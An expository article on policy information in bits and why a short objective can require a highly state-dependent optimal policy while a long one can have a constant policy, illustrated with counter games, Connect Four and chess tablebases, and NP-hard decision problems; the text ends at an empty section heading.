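# Simple objectives with information-dense optimal policies, and elaborate objectives with near-constant ones

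## How policy information is measured, and what makes an objective simple

Policy information measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions depend on the situation it is in. An agent here is anything that responds to situations, such as a person, a bee or a program. Its policy information is zero if it does the same thing in every situation, and highest if it responds differently to each one. The idea comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Researchers in artificial life, psychology and machine learning have applied it to behavior since the early 2000s.

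How much behavior varies does not, in general, show how complex the goal behind it is. People tend to assume that unvarying behavior reflects a simple goal and that behavior that responds to every detail reflects a complicated one. But a goal that fits on one line can require a different act in every situation, and one that takes pages to write down can require the same act in all of them.

### States, actions, reward and policy

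Tennis is an everyday example. When a ball comes over the net, the state is everything about the situation that could matter to the player's choice, such as the ball's position, speed and spin. The action is the stroke. The environment dynamics determine what follows from a given stroke in a given state, including the bounce and the opponent's reply. Because much of this depends on chance, the dynamics give a probability for each possible next state. The reward is a number that scores what happens, say 1 for a point won and 0 otherwise, and the rule that assigns rewards is the player's objective, or goal. The policy is the rule that gives a stroke, or a probability for each stroke, in every state.

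Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, describe these elements as a Markov decision process. This is the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the player got there. A policy is optimal if no other policy scores higher on the objective in the given environment.

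The objective and the policy are easy to confuse because both are rules about the same states and actions. The objective scores those states and actions, while the policy selects which action to take in each state. Deriving either one from the other requires the environment's dynamics. For example, a tennis player trying to win points needs different strokes on clay than on grass.

Deng and Haith (2024) point out in *Use-dependent Biases as Optimal Action under Information Bottleneck* that a novice will probably swing the same way whatever the spin on the ball, while an expert adjusts the stroke to it. Both may have the same goal, but they differ in how finely their actions follow the state, which is what policy information measures.

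### Two ways to write the same number

The starting point is entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. If p(a) is the overall probability that the agent takes action a, across all the states it meets, then the entropy of its actions is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

This is the uncertainty about the action for someone who has not seen the state. The conditional entropy H(A|S) is the uncertainty that remains after a look at the state, averaged over states according to how often each one occurs. Policy information is the difference:

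I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S).

van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, explain the subtraction with a blindfold. Suppose an agent's policy prescribes one action in four states out of five. Blindfolded, the agent could do no better at following its own policy than to take that action with probability 0.8. If the remaining state calls for one particular other action and all five are equally likely, the uncertainty under the blindfold is 0.72 bits. Take the blindfold off and no uncertainty is left, so the policy uses 0.72 bits about the state.

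Suppose that half the balls a player receives have topspin and half have backspin, and that the player has two strokes, one suited to each. An expert who always matches stroke to spin has H(A) = 1 and H(A|S) = 0, so the expert's policy information is 1 bit. The novice, who uses only one stroke, has 0 bits. A player who matches them nine times in ten still uses each stroke half the time, so H(A) is still 1. But H(A|S), the uncertainty about the stroke that remains once the spin is known, is 0.47 bits, so this player's policy information is 0.53 bits.

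One can reach the same figure by a different route, which Tishby and Polani derive and which Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, take as their working definition. For each state s, compare the probabilities π(a|s) that the policy gives to the actions in that state with the overall probabilities p(a). The comparison is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

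D(s) = Σ π(a|s) log₂ [π(a|s) / p(a)].

The average of D(s) over states is I(S;A). For the player who is right nine times in ten, each state gives 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.76 − 0.23, which is 0.53 bits again. This version also shows that states requiring an unusual action contribute much more than states where the agent does roughly what it does everywhere.

A policy can have zero bits in two ways, as van Dijk and Polani note. An agent may take the same action in every state, or it may choose at random among several actions with the same probabilities in every state. A player who tosses a coin before each stroke has H(A) = 1, but H(A|S) is also 1, so the difference is zero. Both policies count as constant here, since even the coin-tosser's varied strokes do not depend on the ball.

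I(S;A) can be at most log₂ of the number of actions. It cannot exceed H(A), because conditional entropy is never negative, and H(A) is greatest when all actions are equally likely, in which case it equals the logarithm of their number. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(S;A) cannot exceed the entropy of the states either. Liu and Gershman (2025), who call I(S;A) policy complexity, illustrate the limit in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* with a task of six equally likely states, each with its own best action. Matching every state to its best action takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Someone who considers only two of the six actions cannot exceed 1 bit, however closely they study the state.

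A low figure may be due to the ceiling. An agent with two buttons can never score more than 1 bit, even if the right choice depends on a million details.

Policy information also depends on how often each state occurs. If nine balls in ten carry topspin, the expert's policy information drops from 1 bit to 0.47, although the expert plays by the same rule. According to van Dijk and Polani, the traditional approach holds the distribution of states fixed, usually with all states equally likely. Wu and Sims average over the states that the agent actually visits, which depend on its actions. Both choices are valid, but figures based on different choices are not comparable.

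### When several policies are optimal

So far the measure applies to a policy. Measuring how much information an objective requires means looking at its optimal policies, and there may be more than one.

Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues show the difficulty with a small example in *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*. The example has two equally likely states and two actions. In state 1 only action 1 is optimal, and in state 2 both actions are equally good. An agent that takes action 2 in state 2 uses 1 bit of information about the state, and one that picks at random in state 2 uses 0.31 bits. An agent that always takes action 1 uses none and earns just as much reward. The objective therefore requires no information about the state, and the other two agents use some only because of how they break the tie in state 2.

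The remedy is to take the lowest I(S;A) among all optimal policies. Polani and colleagues call this quantity relevant information, and minimum policy information is another name for it. It is zero if one action is optimal in every state. If each state has a single best action and no two states share it, an optimal policy must distinguish every state, so the minimum equals the entropy of the states.

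The definition ignores how much is at stake. Polani and colleagues imagine a quiz show with two doors and a prize of 100,000 behind one of them. The contestant needs 1 bit whether the other door hides nothing or 99,999, because only one door is strictly best in either case. For this reason they also consider a looser version, which *A space of goals* (2021) restates as the least I(S;A) that achieves a given average utility.

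The difference can be large. Polani and colleagues computed both versions for a colony of cells that must reach a threshold size before it can reproduce. At each step the colony stakes some of its cells on growth. The staked cells double in number with a probability below one half and otherwise die, while the cells held back lose a fixed proportion of their number. The state is the colony's size, from 0 to 99, and the action is the number of cells staked. When the cells held back lose half their number at each step, the optimal strategy takes about 4.84 bits. A strategy that takes 1.73 bits lowers the average chance of success only from about 0.28 to 0.27.

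The colony also shows that the number of bits an optimal strategy takes depends on the environment as well as the objective. The colony's objective is always to reach the threshold, but the optimal strategy takes about 3.70 bits when the cells held back lose nothing, 5.36 when they lose a tenth at each step, and 4.84 when they lose half.

Policy information is easy to confuse with the information an optimal policy provides about its environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much knowing the optimal policy reveals about an environment's dynamics. They assumed n states, m actions and no prior reason to favor any dynamics over any other. For any reward over states that is not the same everywhere, each of the mⁿ possible policies is then optimal in an equal share of environments, so learning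 which one is optimal provides n log₂ m bits. With eight states and eight actions, that is 24 bits, even if the optimal policy is "always take the third action", whose policy information is zero. Goal information is a third quantity, the number of bits that an action reveals about which goal an agent has.

### What makes an objective simple

An objective is simple here if a short computer program can specify it. The length of the shortest such program is the objective's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of ten thousand 1s, which has a short description because a one-line loop can print it. The shortest program for a string of coin tosses usually has to contain the whole string. The definition also applies to functions. An objective is a function that takes a state and an action and returns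 a number, and a policy is also a function, so each has its own description length.

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom, collected 98 of them, and translated each by hand into a small programming language. Each program takes a record of what the player did and returns a score. A game of throwing a ball into a bin takes few clauses to write. One participant's game takes more, because the player must throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

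The choice of programming language changes description lengths, but by no more than a constant that does not depend on the object. Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that the theory works best for long strings and that an exact figure for one small object means little. No program can compute the shortest description for every object, so in practice people run a compressor such as gzip and use the size of its output to approximate the shortest length.

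Description length is a property of a single rule, whereas policy information is an average over situations, weighted by how often each occurs. The two can differ greatly. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) observe in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that a source that can send only two different messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, even though each message may be arbitrarily complex.

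### Repeating a symbol

Suppose a screen shows one of eight equally likely symbols, and a keyboard has a key for each. The objective is "repeat the symbol shown". The agent earns 1 for pressing the matching key and 0 for pressing any other. The next symbol is random, whatever the agent pressed.

The objective can be stated in one line. The only optimal policy is to press the matching key, and under it each key gets an eighth of the presses, so H(A) = log₂ 8 = 3. The symbol determines the key, so H(A|S) = 0. The same is true of every deterministic policy, meaning one that never randomizes, and *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) uses this to reduce I(S;A) to the entropy of the actions. The policy information is therefore 3 bits. This is the minimum for an optimal policy, since there is only one, and the maximum for any policy with eight keys. Any agent that cannot see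 the screen will earn an eighth of the available reward on average.

With 1,024 symbols and as many keys, the objective would still take one line and the policy would need 10 bits.

This policy is simple, since "copy the input" is about as short as a program gets, but an observer who saw only the keys would take the sequence for noise. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) describes nearly the same situation, in which an environment produces an incompressible stream of observations and gives the best reward for a simple function of them, such as repeating each one.

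The one-line objective relies on the keys having the same labels as the symbols on the screen. If someone shuffled the keys, the objective would have to list which key goes with which symbol. There are 40,320 possible lists, so specifying one takes about 15 bits. The objective would be longer, but the policy information would still be exactly 3 bits, because I(S;A) depends on how often states and actions occur together, not on their labels.

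### A table of 64 rewards

This example keeps the eight symbols and eight keys but changes the scoring. The agent's objective is now a table of scores, with a row for each symbol and a column for each key. To build it, we draw each of the 64 entries at random from the whole numbers 0 to 255, then add 256 to every entry in one key's column, say the third. A row that began 17, 203, 88, 41 now begins 17, 203, 344, 41.

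The shortest program for this objective is long. At 8 bits per number, the table takes 512 bits, and recording which column went up takes a few more. By the counting argument in Grünwald and Vitányi, fewer than one in 2ᵏ random strings can be compressed by more than k bits, so the chance of shortening these 512 bits by more than 20 is below one in a million. The shortest program therefore almost certainly contains more or less the whole table.

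The optimal policy is to press the third key. Its entry is at least 256 in every row and no other entry exceeds 255, so there are no ties. H(A) and H(A|S) are both zero, so the policy information is 0 bits, however often each symbol appears. As before, this assumes that the keys don't affect the next symbol. If they did, it might be better to give up some reward now to reach a row with larger entries.

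The table shows that a long objective can have a constant optimal policy, but not that this is common. Without the extra 256, the best key in each row would be random, and the optimal policy would take about 2.2 bits on average. The chance of the same key being best in all eight rows would be roughly one in two million. The policy is constant because one action has an advantage large enough to outweigh everything else in the table, and the length of the objective doesn't affect this.

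*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) suggests that intelligent systems may in general have simple objectives and complex means of achieving them, and that this gap will widen as the systems become more capable. The colony of cells matches that description fairly well, but the table is the opposite case. An observer who could see the symbols and the keys but not the scoring would measure 3 bits in the symbol task and 0 bits in the table. If the observer assumed that fewer bits meant a simpler goal, they would rank the two goals in the wrong order. Does a low I(S;A), then, provide any evidence about how simple the agent's goal is?

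## Board games: a short winning condition and a very large table of best moves

In many board games the objective fits in a sentence, but the best move can depend on the position of every piece. Mathematicians and programmers have solved some of these games, meaning they have worked out how the game ends if neither player makes a mistake. For a solved game, one can compare the length of the objective with the size of the best policy.

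### Taking counters

Two players take turns removing 1, 2 or 3 counters from a heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

Anyone can solve this game by hand, starting from the smallest heaps. A player who faces 1, 2 or 3 counters takes them all and wins. A player who faces 4 loses to a competent opponent, because every move leaves 1, 2 or 3. A player who faces 5, 6 or 7 can win by leaving 4. Every move from 8 leaves 5, 6 or 7, so 8 is a loss. The pattern continues for larger heaps. Multiples of 4 are lost, and every other heap has exactly one winning move, which is to take the remainder on division by 4. For example, a player who faces 11 counters wins by taking 3 and leaving 8.

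Suppose heaps of 1 to 12 counters are equally likely. The player to move can win from nine of them. The winning move is to take 1 from heaps of 1, 5 and 9, 2 from heaps of 2, 6 and 10, and 3 from heaps of 3, 7 and 11. Over these nine heaps, each move occurs a third of the time and the heap determines the move, so the policy information is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

Heaps of 4, 8 and 12 are lost against a perfect opponent whatever the player does, so all three moves tie. How the player breaks these ties affects the figure, as it did in the two-state example from Polani and colleagues. A player who always takes 1 from a lost heap takes 1 in half of all positions and takes 2 or 3 in a quarter each, which gives 1.5 bits. A player who picks at random from a lost heap makes each move a third of the time there, the same as their average over all positions, so the lost heaps add nothing and the total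 is 9/12 × 1.58, or 1.19 bits. This is the minimum, because each move is best in a third of the winning heaps, so those heaps contribute at least 1.19 bits however the player breaks the ties, and no heap can contribute less than zero.

Both figures would be the same with heaps of up to 12 million counters, because the player needs only the remainder, and the number of possible remainders doesn't grow.

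If the environment also allows a fourth action, "take all", the goal is still to take the last counter, but a player can now do so immediately from any heap. The constant policy of always choosing "take all" is therefore optimal, and the minimum policy information falls from 1.19 bits to 0.

The zero also depends on how one describes the actions. Suppose the rules instead let players name any number from 1 up to the size of the heap. The only winning move is again to take the whole heap, because the opponent would take anything left over. But the player now has to name a different number for each of the 12 heaps, which requires log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits, even though the same counters leave the table in both versions. Shuffling the keys in the symbol task had no such effect because each key's new label held for every symbol, whereas "take all" stands for a different number at every heap.

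### Connect Four

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into an upright board with seven columns and six rows. Each disc falls to the lowest free cell in its column, and the first player to get four in a line wins. The objective is also very short in code. *John's Connect Four Playground*, by the computer scientist John Tromp, describes a test for a win that takes eight elementary operations on the bits that encode the board.

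Steele and Larremore (2024), in *Misère Connect Four is Solved*, describe three levels of solving a game that the computer scientist Victor Allis proposed. An ultra-weak solution establishes who wins from the starting position, without necessarily showing how. A weak solution gives one player a way to achieve that result from the start, whatever the opponent does. A strong solution gives perfect play for both players from every legal position, including those that only a blunder could produce.

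James Allen and Allis independently found weak solutions to Connect Four 15 days apart in October 1988, showing that the first player can force a win. Tromp produced a strong solution around 1995, but it relied on a search during play. A complete table of results seemed infeasible until Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, produced one in 47 hours on a single processor core. The 89.6 GB table covers all 4,531,985,219,092 positions that can arise.

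Böck's program starts from the empty board and collects every position that can occur after one move, two moves and so on up to 42, when the board is full. It then works backward to classify each position. A position is a win for the player to move if some move leads to a loss for the opponent, a draw if no move wins but some move leads to a draw, and a loss otherwise.

Böck's 89.6 GB table holds about 717 billion bits, or 0.16 bits per position. Recording each position separately as a win, draw or loss would take log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per position, and about 900 GB in total. The table is ten times smaller because it handles positions in sets. It consists of binary decision diagrams, networks of yes-or-no tests on the cells of the board. Positions that differ in some cells but need the same remaining tests share that part of the network.

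The table stores only the result of each position, so to choose a move, a player looks up the position that each available column would lead to and picks one that is lost for the opponent. On the empty board, the center column wins, two columns draw and the other four lose. When several columns win, the player can choose any of them. The board fills up after at most 42 moves, so a player who keeps choosing winning columns must eventually win.

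Böck also wrote a search that finds the fastest win or, in a lost position, the slowest loss. This objective is slightly different because it scores earlier wins higher, which breaks many of the ties. Every policy that is optimal for winning quickly is also optimal for winning, but not vice versa. The minimum policy information for winning quickly is therefore at least as high as for winning over the same positions, and it may be higher.

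Neither figure can exceed log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits, because there are only seven columns to choose from. The table is about 250 billion times larger than that because it has to cover every position, whereas policy information is an average for a single move. A plain list of one recommended column per position would need only 2.8 bits per entry, but its 4.5 trillion entries would fill about 1.6 TB.

The size of the table is also a poor guide to the description length of the policy. Tromp's strong solution uses a file of only 12 KB, which contains the results of about 68,000 positions eight moves into the game. With this file, a search program can evaluate any position in seconds. Compiling those results took about 40,000 computing hours on the workstations of the time. Modern programs don't need the file. In *Optimal Strategy for Connect 4*, an April 2026 Hacker News discussion, Tromp posted a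 run that solved the game from the empty board in under two and a half minutes on one core of a 2013 processor.

Given enough time, such a program can find a best move in any position, so the description length of an optimal policy is at most the length of the program, which is short. Böck's table is large because it replaces most of the searching with storage.

### Winning from the start, and losing on purpose

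A player who only wants to win from the empty board can ignore most positions. The programmer and video maker known as 2swap published a weak solution based on this principle. It has the first player open in the center, so it doesn't cover any other opening.

The solution combines a small tree of opening moves with a compact set of patterns. Once play reaches the end of a branch, a pattern determines the first player's reply to any move by the opponent, without search. Random Chaos' *Connect 4 Weakly Solved in 150KB With Zero Runtime Search*, a machine-written summary of the project, gives the solution's size as about 150 kilobytes. If that figure is right, Böck's table is about 600,000 times larger.

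This comparison makes the weak solution look slightly better than it is. 2swap compared it with a strong solution of 14 TB, or 350 GB compressed. Tromp objected in the Hacker News discussion that this relies on an overly strict idea of a strong solution, since 12 KB and a few seconds of search are enough to play perfectly from any position. 2swap's solution saves space by leaving out positions and needs no search, while Tromp's covers every position but requires more computation during play. Theorists have proved that the best policies for some decision problems have no compact form, so neither kind of saving is available for them.

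Reversing the objective makes Connect Four much easier. In the misère version, whoever gets four in a line loses. Steele and Larremore proved that the second player can always win by following one rule, playing in the column the opponent has just used.

The proof relies on the second player always playing directly on top of the first player's last disc. The first player has to begin in row 1, the bottom row, and after each reply the only available cells are in odd rows again. Each column has six cells, so there is always room to reply. The first player therefore gets only odd rows and the second player only even ones. Neither can make a vertical or diagonal line, because any such line would include both odd and even rows. The second player cannot be first to make a horizontal line either, because each of their discs sits on top of one the opponent has already played. As the columns fill up,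 the first player eventually has to complete four in the bottom row, at the latest on move 37.

This rule takes one sentence to state, but the moves it produces vary with the board. If the opponent uses all seven columns equally often, the second player does too, and the board determines every reply. The policy information is then log₂ 7 bits per move, the most that seven columns allow, though some other winning policy might use less.

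The ordinary and misère objectives are equally long, since they differ only in who wins when four discs line up. The misère version of a game is not always easier to play perfectly. Steele and Larremore point out that checkers and misère chess have weak solutions, while misère checkers and chess do not.

### Chess endings

The objective in chess is to checkmate the opposing king. Nobody has solved the game from its starting position, but programmers have built complete tables for positions with few pieces left. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished a set for seven pieces, counting both kings, in 2018. According to revoof's announcement on the chess site Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, the set covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions and takes up 18.4 TB. That works out to about 0.35 bits per position.

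With eight pieces there are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions, roughly 90 times as many as with seven. Lichess' *Op1* presents a partial set of 63 TiB (about 69 TB) covering 1.3% of these positions. Each has at least one white pawn and one black pawn in each other's way on the same file, as do about half of the eight-piece endings that people actually reach. In May 2026 de Man, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, estimated that the full set would take 1.5 to 2 petabytes and did not expect anyone to complete it before the end of 2030.

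Chess tables store a distance as well as a result, because a player in a won position can move pieces back and forth without getting any closer to checkmate. This can't go on in Connect Four, where the board fills up. The distance can be the number of moves to checkmate, to the next winning capture or promotion, or to the next winning capture or pawn move, and the best move in a position can depend on which is used. The partial eight-piece set uses captures and promotions. The seven-piece set uses captures and pawn moves, because the rules allow a draw after 50 moves without either, and only choosing moves by this distance reliably avoids such a draw when it can be avoided.

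The size of a chess table depends on which of these quantities it stores. De Man generated tables for a king and six knights against a lone king, in which the file of results takes 48 MB and the file of distances 1.76 GB. The knights nearly always win, so the results compress very well, but the time they need to win varies from one position to the next. De Man found the opposite for four knights against two rooks, where the results take 20.4 GB and the distances only 5.1 GB, because many of the positions are draws and a draw has no distance to record. These sizes reflect how predictable the stored numbers are, not how much the best move varies with the position.

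The upper limit on policy information per move is a little higher in chess than in Connect Four. A chess move consists of a starting square, a destination and, when a pawn promotes, a choice of piece. The 64 × 64 pairs of squares take 12 bits, and promotion choices add only a fraction of a bit. Each move therefore carries less than 13 bits, whether the player is a beginner or a perfect player with petabytes of tables.

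### How complex is a program that plays chess?

The gap between a short program and the large object it produces also exists in systems that learn. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its core is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns a position into an evaluation and a list of promising moves. The AI safety researchers Steven Byrnes and Michele Campolo disagreed online about how complex such an agent is.

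Campolo had proposed that agents with goals are those whose policies have short descriptions relative to the size of the environment. A typical policy that someone writes out case by case, with an action for each observation, needs a description about as long as the list of observations. The policy that results from training on a simple reward can have a much shorter one. Campolo's example is a maze in which the exit has a reward of 1 and every other square has the same small negative reward. The rule that assigns these rewards only has to recognize the exit, and it works unchanged in a bigger maze, whereas a written-out policy needs a new entry for every new square. If every square had its own arbitrary reward, the reward rule would be as long as the written-out policy, and there would be no goal that summarized the behavior. (A short description can't be sufficient for having a goal, as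 Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected, because "always take action A" is short as well.)

Byrnes questioned whether training on a simple reward leads to a simple policy. An agent that wins at chess by searching through continuations is about as simple as the goal "win at chess". But a trained network contains a great deal of information about which positions are good, and writing it down takes far more space than writing down the goal.

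Byrnes illustrated the question with round numbers for an imaginary agent. The code that checks for checkmate, and so determines the reward, takes 100 bytes. The code that trains the agent takes 50,000 bytes. The finished network has a billion parameters and takes a billion bytes.

On Campolo's view, the agent's complexity is 50,000 bytes, the length of its training code. Running that code produces the network, so the code is enough to specify every move the agent will make. The training might take a year, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Byrnes gave this answer on Campolo's behalf, but it follows from Campolo's account of a policy as the output of a training procedure applied to a reward.

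The complexity is a billion bytes for Byrnes, who meant the algorithm that runs while the agent plays. It is not 100 bytes, the length of the objective, on either view. That length still matters to Campolo, who treats a policy as having a goal when its reward rule is short compared with the environment.

Byrnes eventually withdrew the objection, saying that the two of them had been thinking about different things. That seems right, but the choice of measure matters in practice. Someone with the training code can read the goal in it, while someone with only the finished network has a billion numbers and no general method for recovering the short program behind them. Byrnes's figure is more realistic for the second person. Connect Four has the same gap between the measures, and there both the program and the table exist. Böck's table takes up 89.6 GB, but by Campolo's measure it is no more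 complex than the program that generated it.

None of the three numbers is the agent's policy information, which is below 13 bits per move, as for any chess player.

Shah had earlier described two tic-tac-toe players that illustrate what these measures miss. They make the same move in every position. One uses the minimax algorithm, which works through all possible continuations and picks the move with the best result against perfect replies. The other uses a lookup table, in effect a long list of if-then statements. Because their policies are identical, I(S;A) and the description length of the policies are the same for both, even though the players run different programs.

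As Shah pointed out, the two players behave differently if the winning condition changes. Suppose that three in a row now loses, as in misère tic-tac-toe. The minimax player needs only the new condition to play perfectly again, while the table player keeps making the old moves until somebody rewrites the table. Under the original rules, no number of recorded games would distinguish the two players.

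## Puzzles built into decision problems: simple rules whose best policy has no compact form

A perfect Connect Four player can be a very large table that answers at once or a small program that searches before each move. Computer scientists have designed decision problems in which, on standard assumptions, every perfect player becomes either enormous or very slow as the problem grows, even though the objective and dynamics remain short and easy to compute. The difficulty comes from a famous puzzle that the designers encoded in the states.

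### A formula and a first choice

The puzzle is 3-SAT, short for 3-satisfiability. It consists of variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions called clauses. Each clause names three variables or their negations and requires at least one of the three to hold. For example, "A or B or not C" fails only if A and B are false and C is true. The list of clauses is called a formula, and it is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false meets every clause. Checking an assignment takes one pass through the list. Finding one that works can be much harder, because n variables have 2ⁿ possible assignments, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables, and no known method is fast for every formula.

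Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this puzzle into a decision problem. Each state consists of a formula with n clauses, the current assignment of its n variables, and a step counter. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Every variable starts as false, and the counter starts at 0.

If the agent's first action is 0, it gives up, waits out the remaining steps and receives 0.5 at the end. If its first action is 1, it sets each variable in order to false or true, then receives 1 if the finished assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if not.

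If the formula is satisfiable, an agent that tries and sets the variables correctly earns 1, so trying is better than giving up. If it is not satisfiable, trying always earns 0 and giving up is better. The optimal first action is therefore action 1, trying, exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so anyone who sees an optimal agent's first action learns whether the formula is satisfiable before the agent sets any variables.

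The rules are easy to compute. Feng and Zhong measured this with circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit for the reward looks up the value of each variable, checks all the clauses in parallel and reads the counter. A circuit for the dynamics changes at most one variable and updates the counter. Longer formulas need more gates, but the number grows only as a fixed power of n, and the longest path through the circuit does not grow. Theorists call this class of circuits AC⁰.

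### What an NP-complete policy is

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that one can check quickly, meaning in time that grows as a fixed power of the question's length. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that a fast method for answering it would give a fast method for every other question in NP.

Computing the policy means deciding whether action 1 is optimal in a given state. This question is in NP because a satisfying assignment proves a "yes" at the starting state and can be checked quickly. It is also at least as hard as 3-SAT. Someone with a formula to solve can pad it to the right length with clauses that are always true, such as "A or not A or A", make it the starting state, and read the answer off the policy. A fast way to compute the policy would therefore give a fast way to solve every problem in NP. Most computer scientists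 believe this is impossible because they believe that NP differs from P, the class of questions with fast methods.

The result is about computing time, not description length. "Try every assignment, and give up if none works" is a complete rule for the first choice, and it takes only a few lines of code. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* states more generally that simple environments cannot have optimal action sequences of high Kolmogorov complexity. The policy can be written as a short program, like Tromp's for Connect Four. But Connect Four has a board of fixed size, whereas here each additional variable doubles the number of assignments to try.

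The same obstacle applies to neural networks that must produce an answer without a long search. Feng and Zhong proved that a network with a fixed number of layers, and a width that grows as a power of n, can represent the reward and the dynamics but not the optimal policy. The proof assumes that NP is larger than TC⁰, a class of fixed-depth circuits whose gates can also compute majorities. They extended the result to transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

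An agent that needs only half the optimum can avoid the difficulty by ignoring the formula. Always choosing 0 earns 0.5 on every formula, and no policy can earn more than 1.

### Easy policies with hard value functions

Feng and Zhong designed another class of problems in which the policy is easy and only the value function is hard. The value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from each state if it acts optimally from then on. Each state contains a circuit of n gates and a list of the gates' values, all unknown at the start. An action picks a gate and fills in its value if the values it depends on are already known. The agent earns 1 if the output gate turns out to be 1.

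The agent can fill in the gates in order without predicting the output. If the output turns out to be 0, no other policy would have earned anything either. But predicting the reward from the start requires evaluating the whole circuit. That problem is P-complete, which means a fast method exists, but theorists doubt that doing many steps in parallel can speed it up much.

Feng and Zhong summarize the results for both classes, each of which they also generalized beyond the original puzzle:

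| Hidden puzzle | Reward and dynamics | Optimal policy | Optimal value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT, or any other NP-complete problem | Easy (AC⁰) | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Evaluating a circuit, or any other P-complete problem | Easy (AC⁰) | Easy (AC⁰) | P-complete |

An earlier example needs no unproved assumption. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, described a row of n bits in which each action flips two bits and the reward comes when all are 0. The agent can reach that state only if the number of 1s is even, so the value function depends on parity, which AC⁰ circuits provably cannot compute. Yet a good policy simply flips two of the 1s. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds a similar gap under certain regularity conditions, where the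 number of actions limits the policy's complexity but the value function can become more complex as the number of states grows.

The reverse gap is impossible when there are few actions, because anyone who can compute the value of each action can pick the best one. Feng and Zhong also trained networks of several sizes to approximate these functions in four simulated robot tasks. The errors were largest for the value function, smaller for the policy, and smallest for the dynamics and the reward. They acknowledge that this order is not universal. If the dynamics are complicated but the reward is always zero, every policy is optimal, so the rules are harder to represent than the policy.

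### Policies with no small circuit

A policy can be hard to find and still be small. Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002), in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, compare this to coloring a graph with three colors so that no two connected points match. Any such coloring has a short description, however long it takes to find. Similarly, a decision problem might have a compact optimal policy that nobody can work out from the rules.

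Liberatore (2004), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, proved that some problems have no such policy, assuming that circuits cannot solve NP-complete problems if their number of gates grows only as a fixed power of the input length. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP because the circuit can differ for each input length and take unlimited time to design, but it is also widely believed.

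In Liberatore's problem, the agent draws variables and negations at random until they form a list of (2n)³ clauses. It then declares the list satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and truth values are then assigned to the variables at random. Declaring "unsatisfiable" always earns 2. Declaring "satisfiable" earns 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the random assignment satisfies the list and 1 otherwise. If a satisfying assignment exists, it has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ of being drawn, so "satisfiable" earns at least 3 − 1/2ⁿ on average. If none exists, "satisfiable" earns 1. The optimal policy is therefore to declare correctly whether the list is satisfiable.

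Any set of clauses over the n variables can come up, so one policy has to work for all of them. A small circuit for that policy would solve 3-SAT for every formula with n variables, which contradicts the assumption. Liberatore showed that the same applies to any compact stored data from which one could quickly compute the best action.

Some unproven assumption is unavoidable here, because Liberatore also proved that if P equals PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with modest memory and unlimited time, then every problem of this kind has a small optimal policy, at least if the policy may use past states as well as the present one. An unconditional proof that some problems have no such policy would therefore prove that P and PSPACE differ, which no one has yet done.

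Liberatore's proof covers only exactly optimal policies, and a nearly optimal policy for this problem is trivial. With n = 3, the agent draws 216 clauses, and the chance that any assignment satisfies them all is below one in a hundred billion, so always declaring "unsatisfiable" earns almost exactly the optimum.

Allender and colleagues ruled out this possibility with a fixed family of problems, one for each input length. They started from a type of game in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that the answer to some question is yes. The verifier questions the prover and can flip a coin, but has limited computing time. In the decision problem, the state is the verifier's internal configuration, and the agent plays the prover, sending one bit at a time. The agent earns a fixed reward if the verifier accepts and nothing otherwise. The reward depends on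 a single bit of the state, so it is a linear function of the state.

Every question in PSPACE has a game like this. If the answer is yes, a good enough prover can convince the verifier, and if it is no, every prover almost certainly fails. If a small circuit could play the prover and earn even a modest share of the optimal reward, one could run the game against it many times and answer "yes" if the verifier ever accepted. Small circuits could then answer every question in PSPACE.

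Allender and colleagues assume that they cannot, which is a safer assumption than Liberatore's because PSPACE contains all of NP. Their assumption implies that, for infinitely many input lengths n, no small circuit achieves 1/n, or even 1/n¹⁰⁰, of the optimum. Under a stronger assumption, no small circuit achieves even an exponentially small fraction of it.

The researchers built these worst cases to be hard. Policies for more ordinary problems often compress well. In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) shrank a decision tree that encoded a policy for 1.5 million states by 90% and lost 1% of the optimal performance.

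### One bit, however hard the choice

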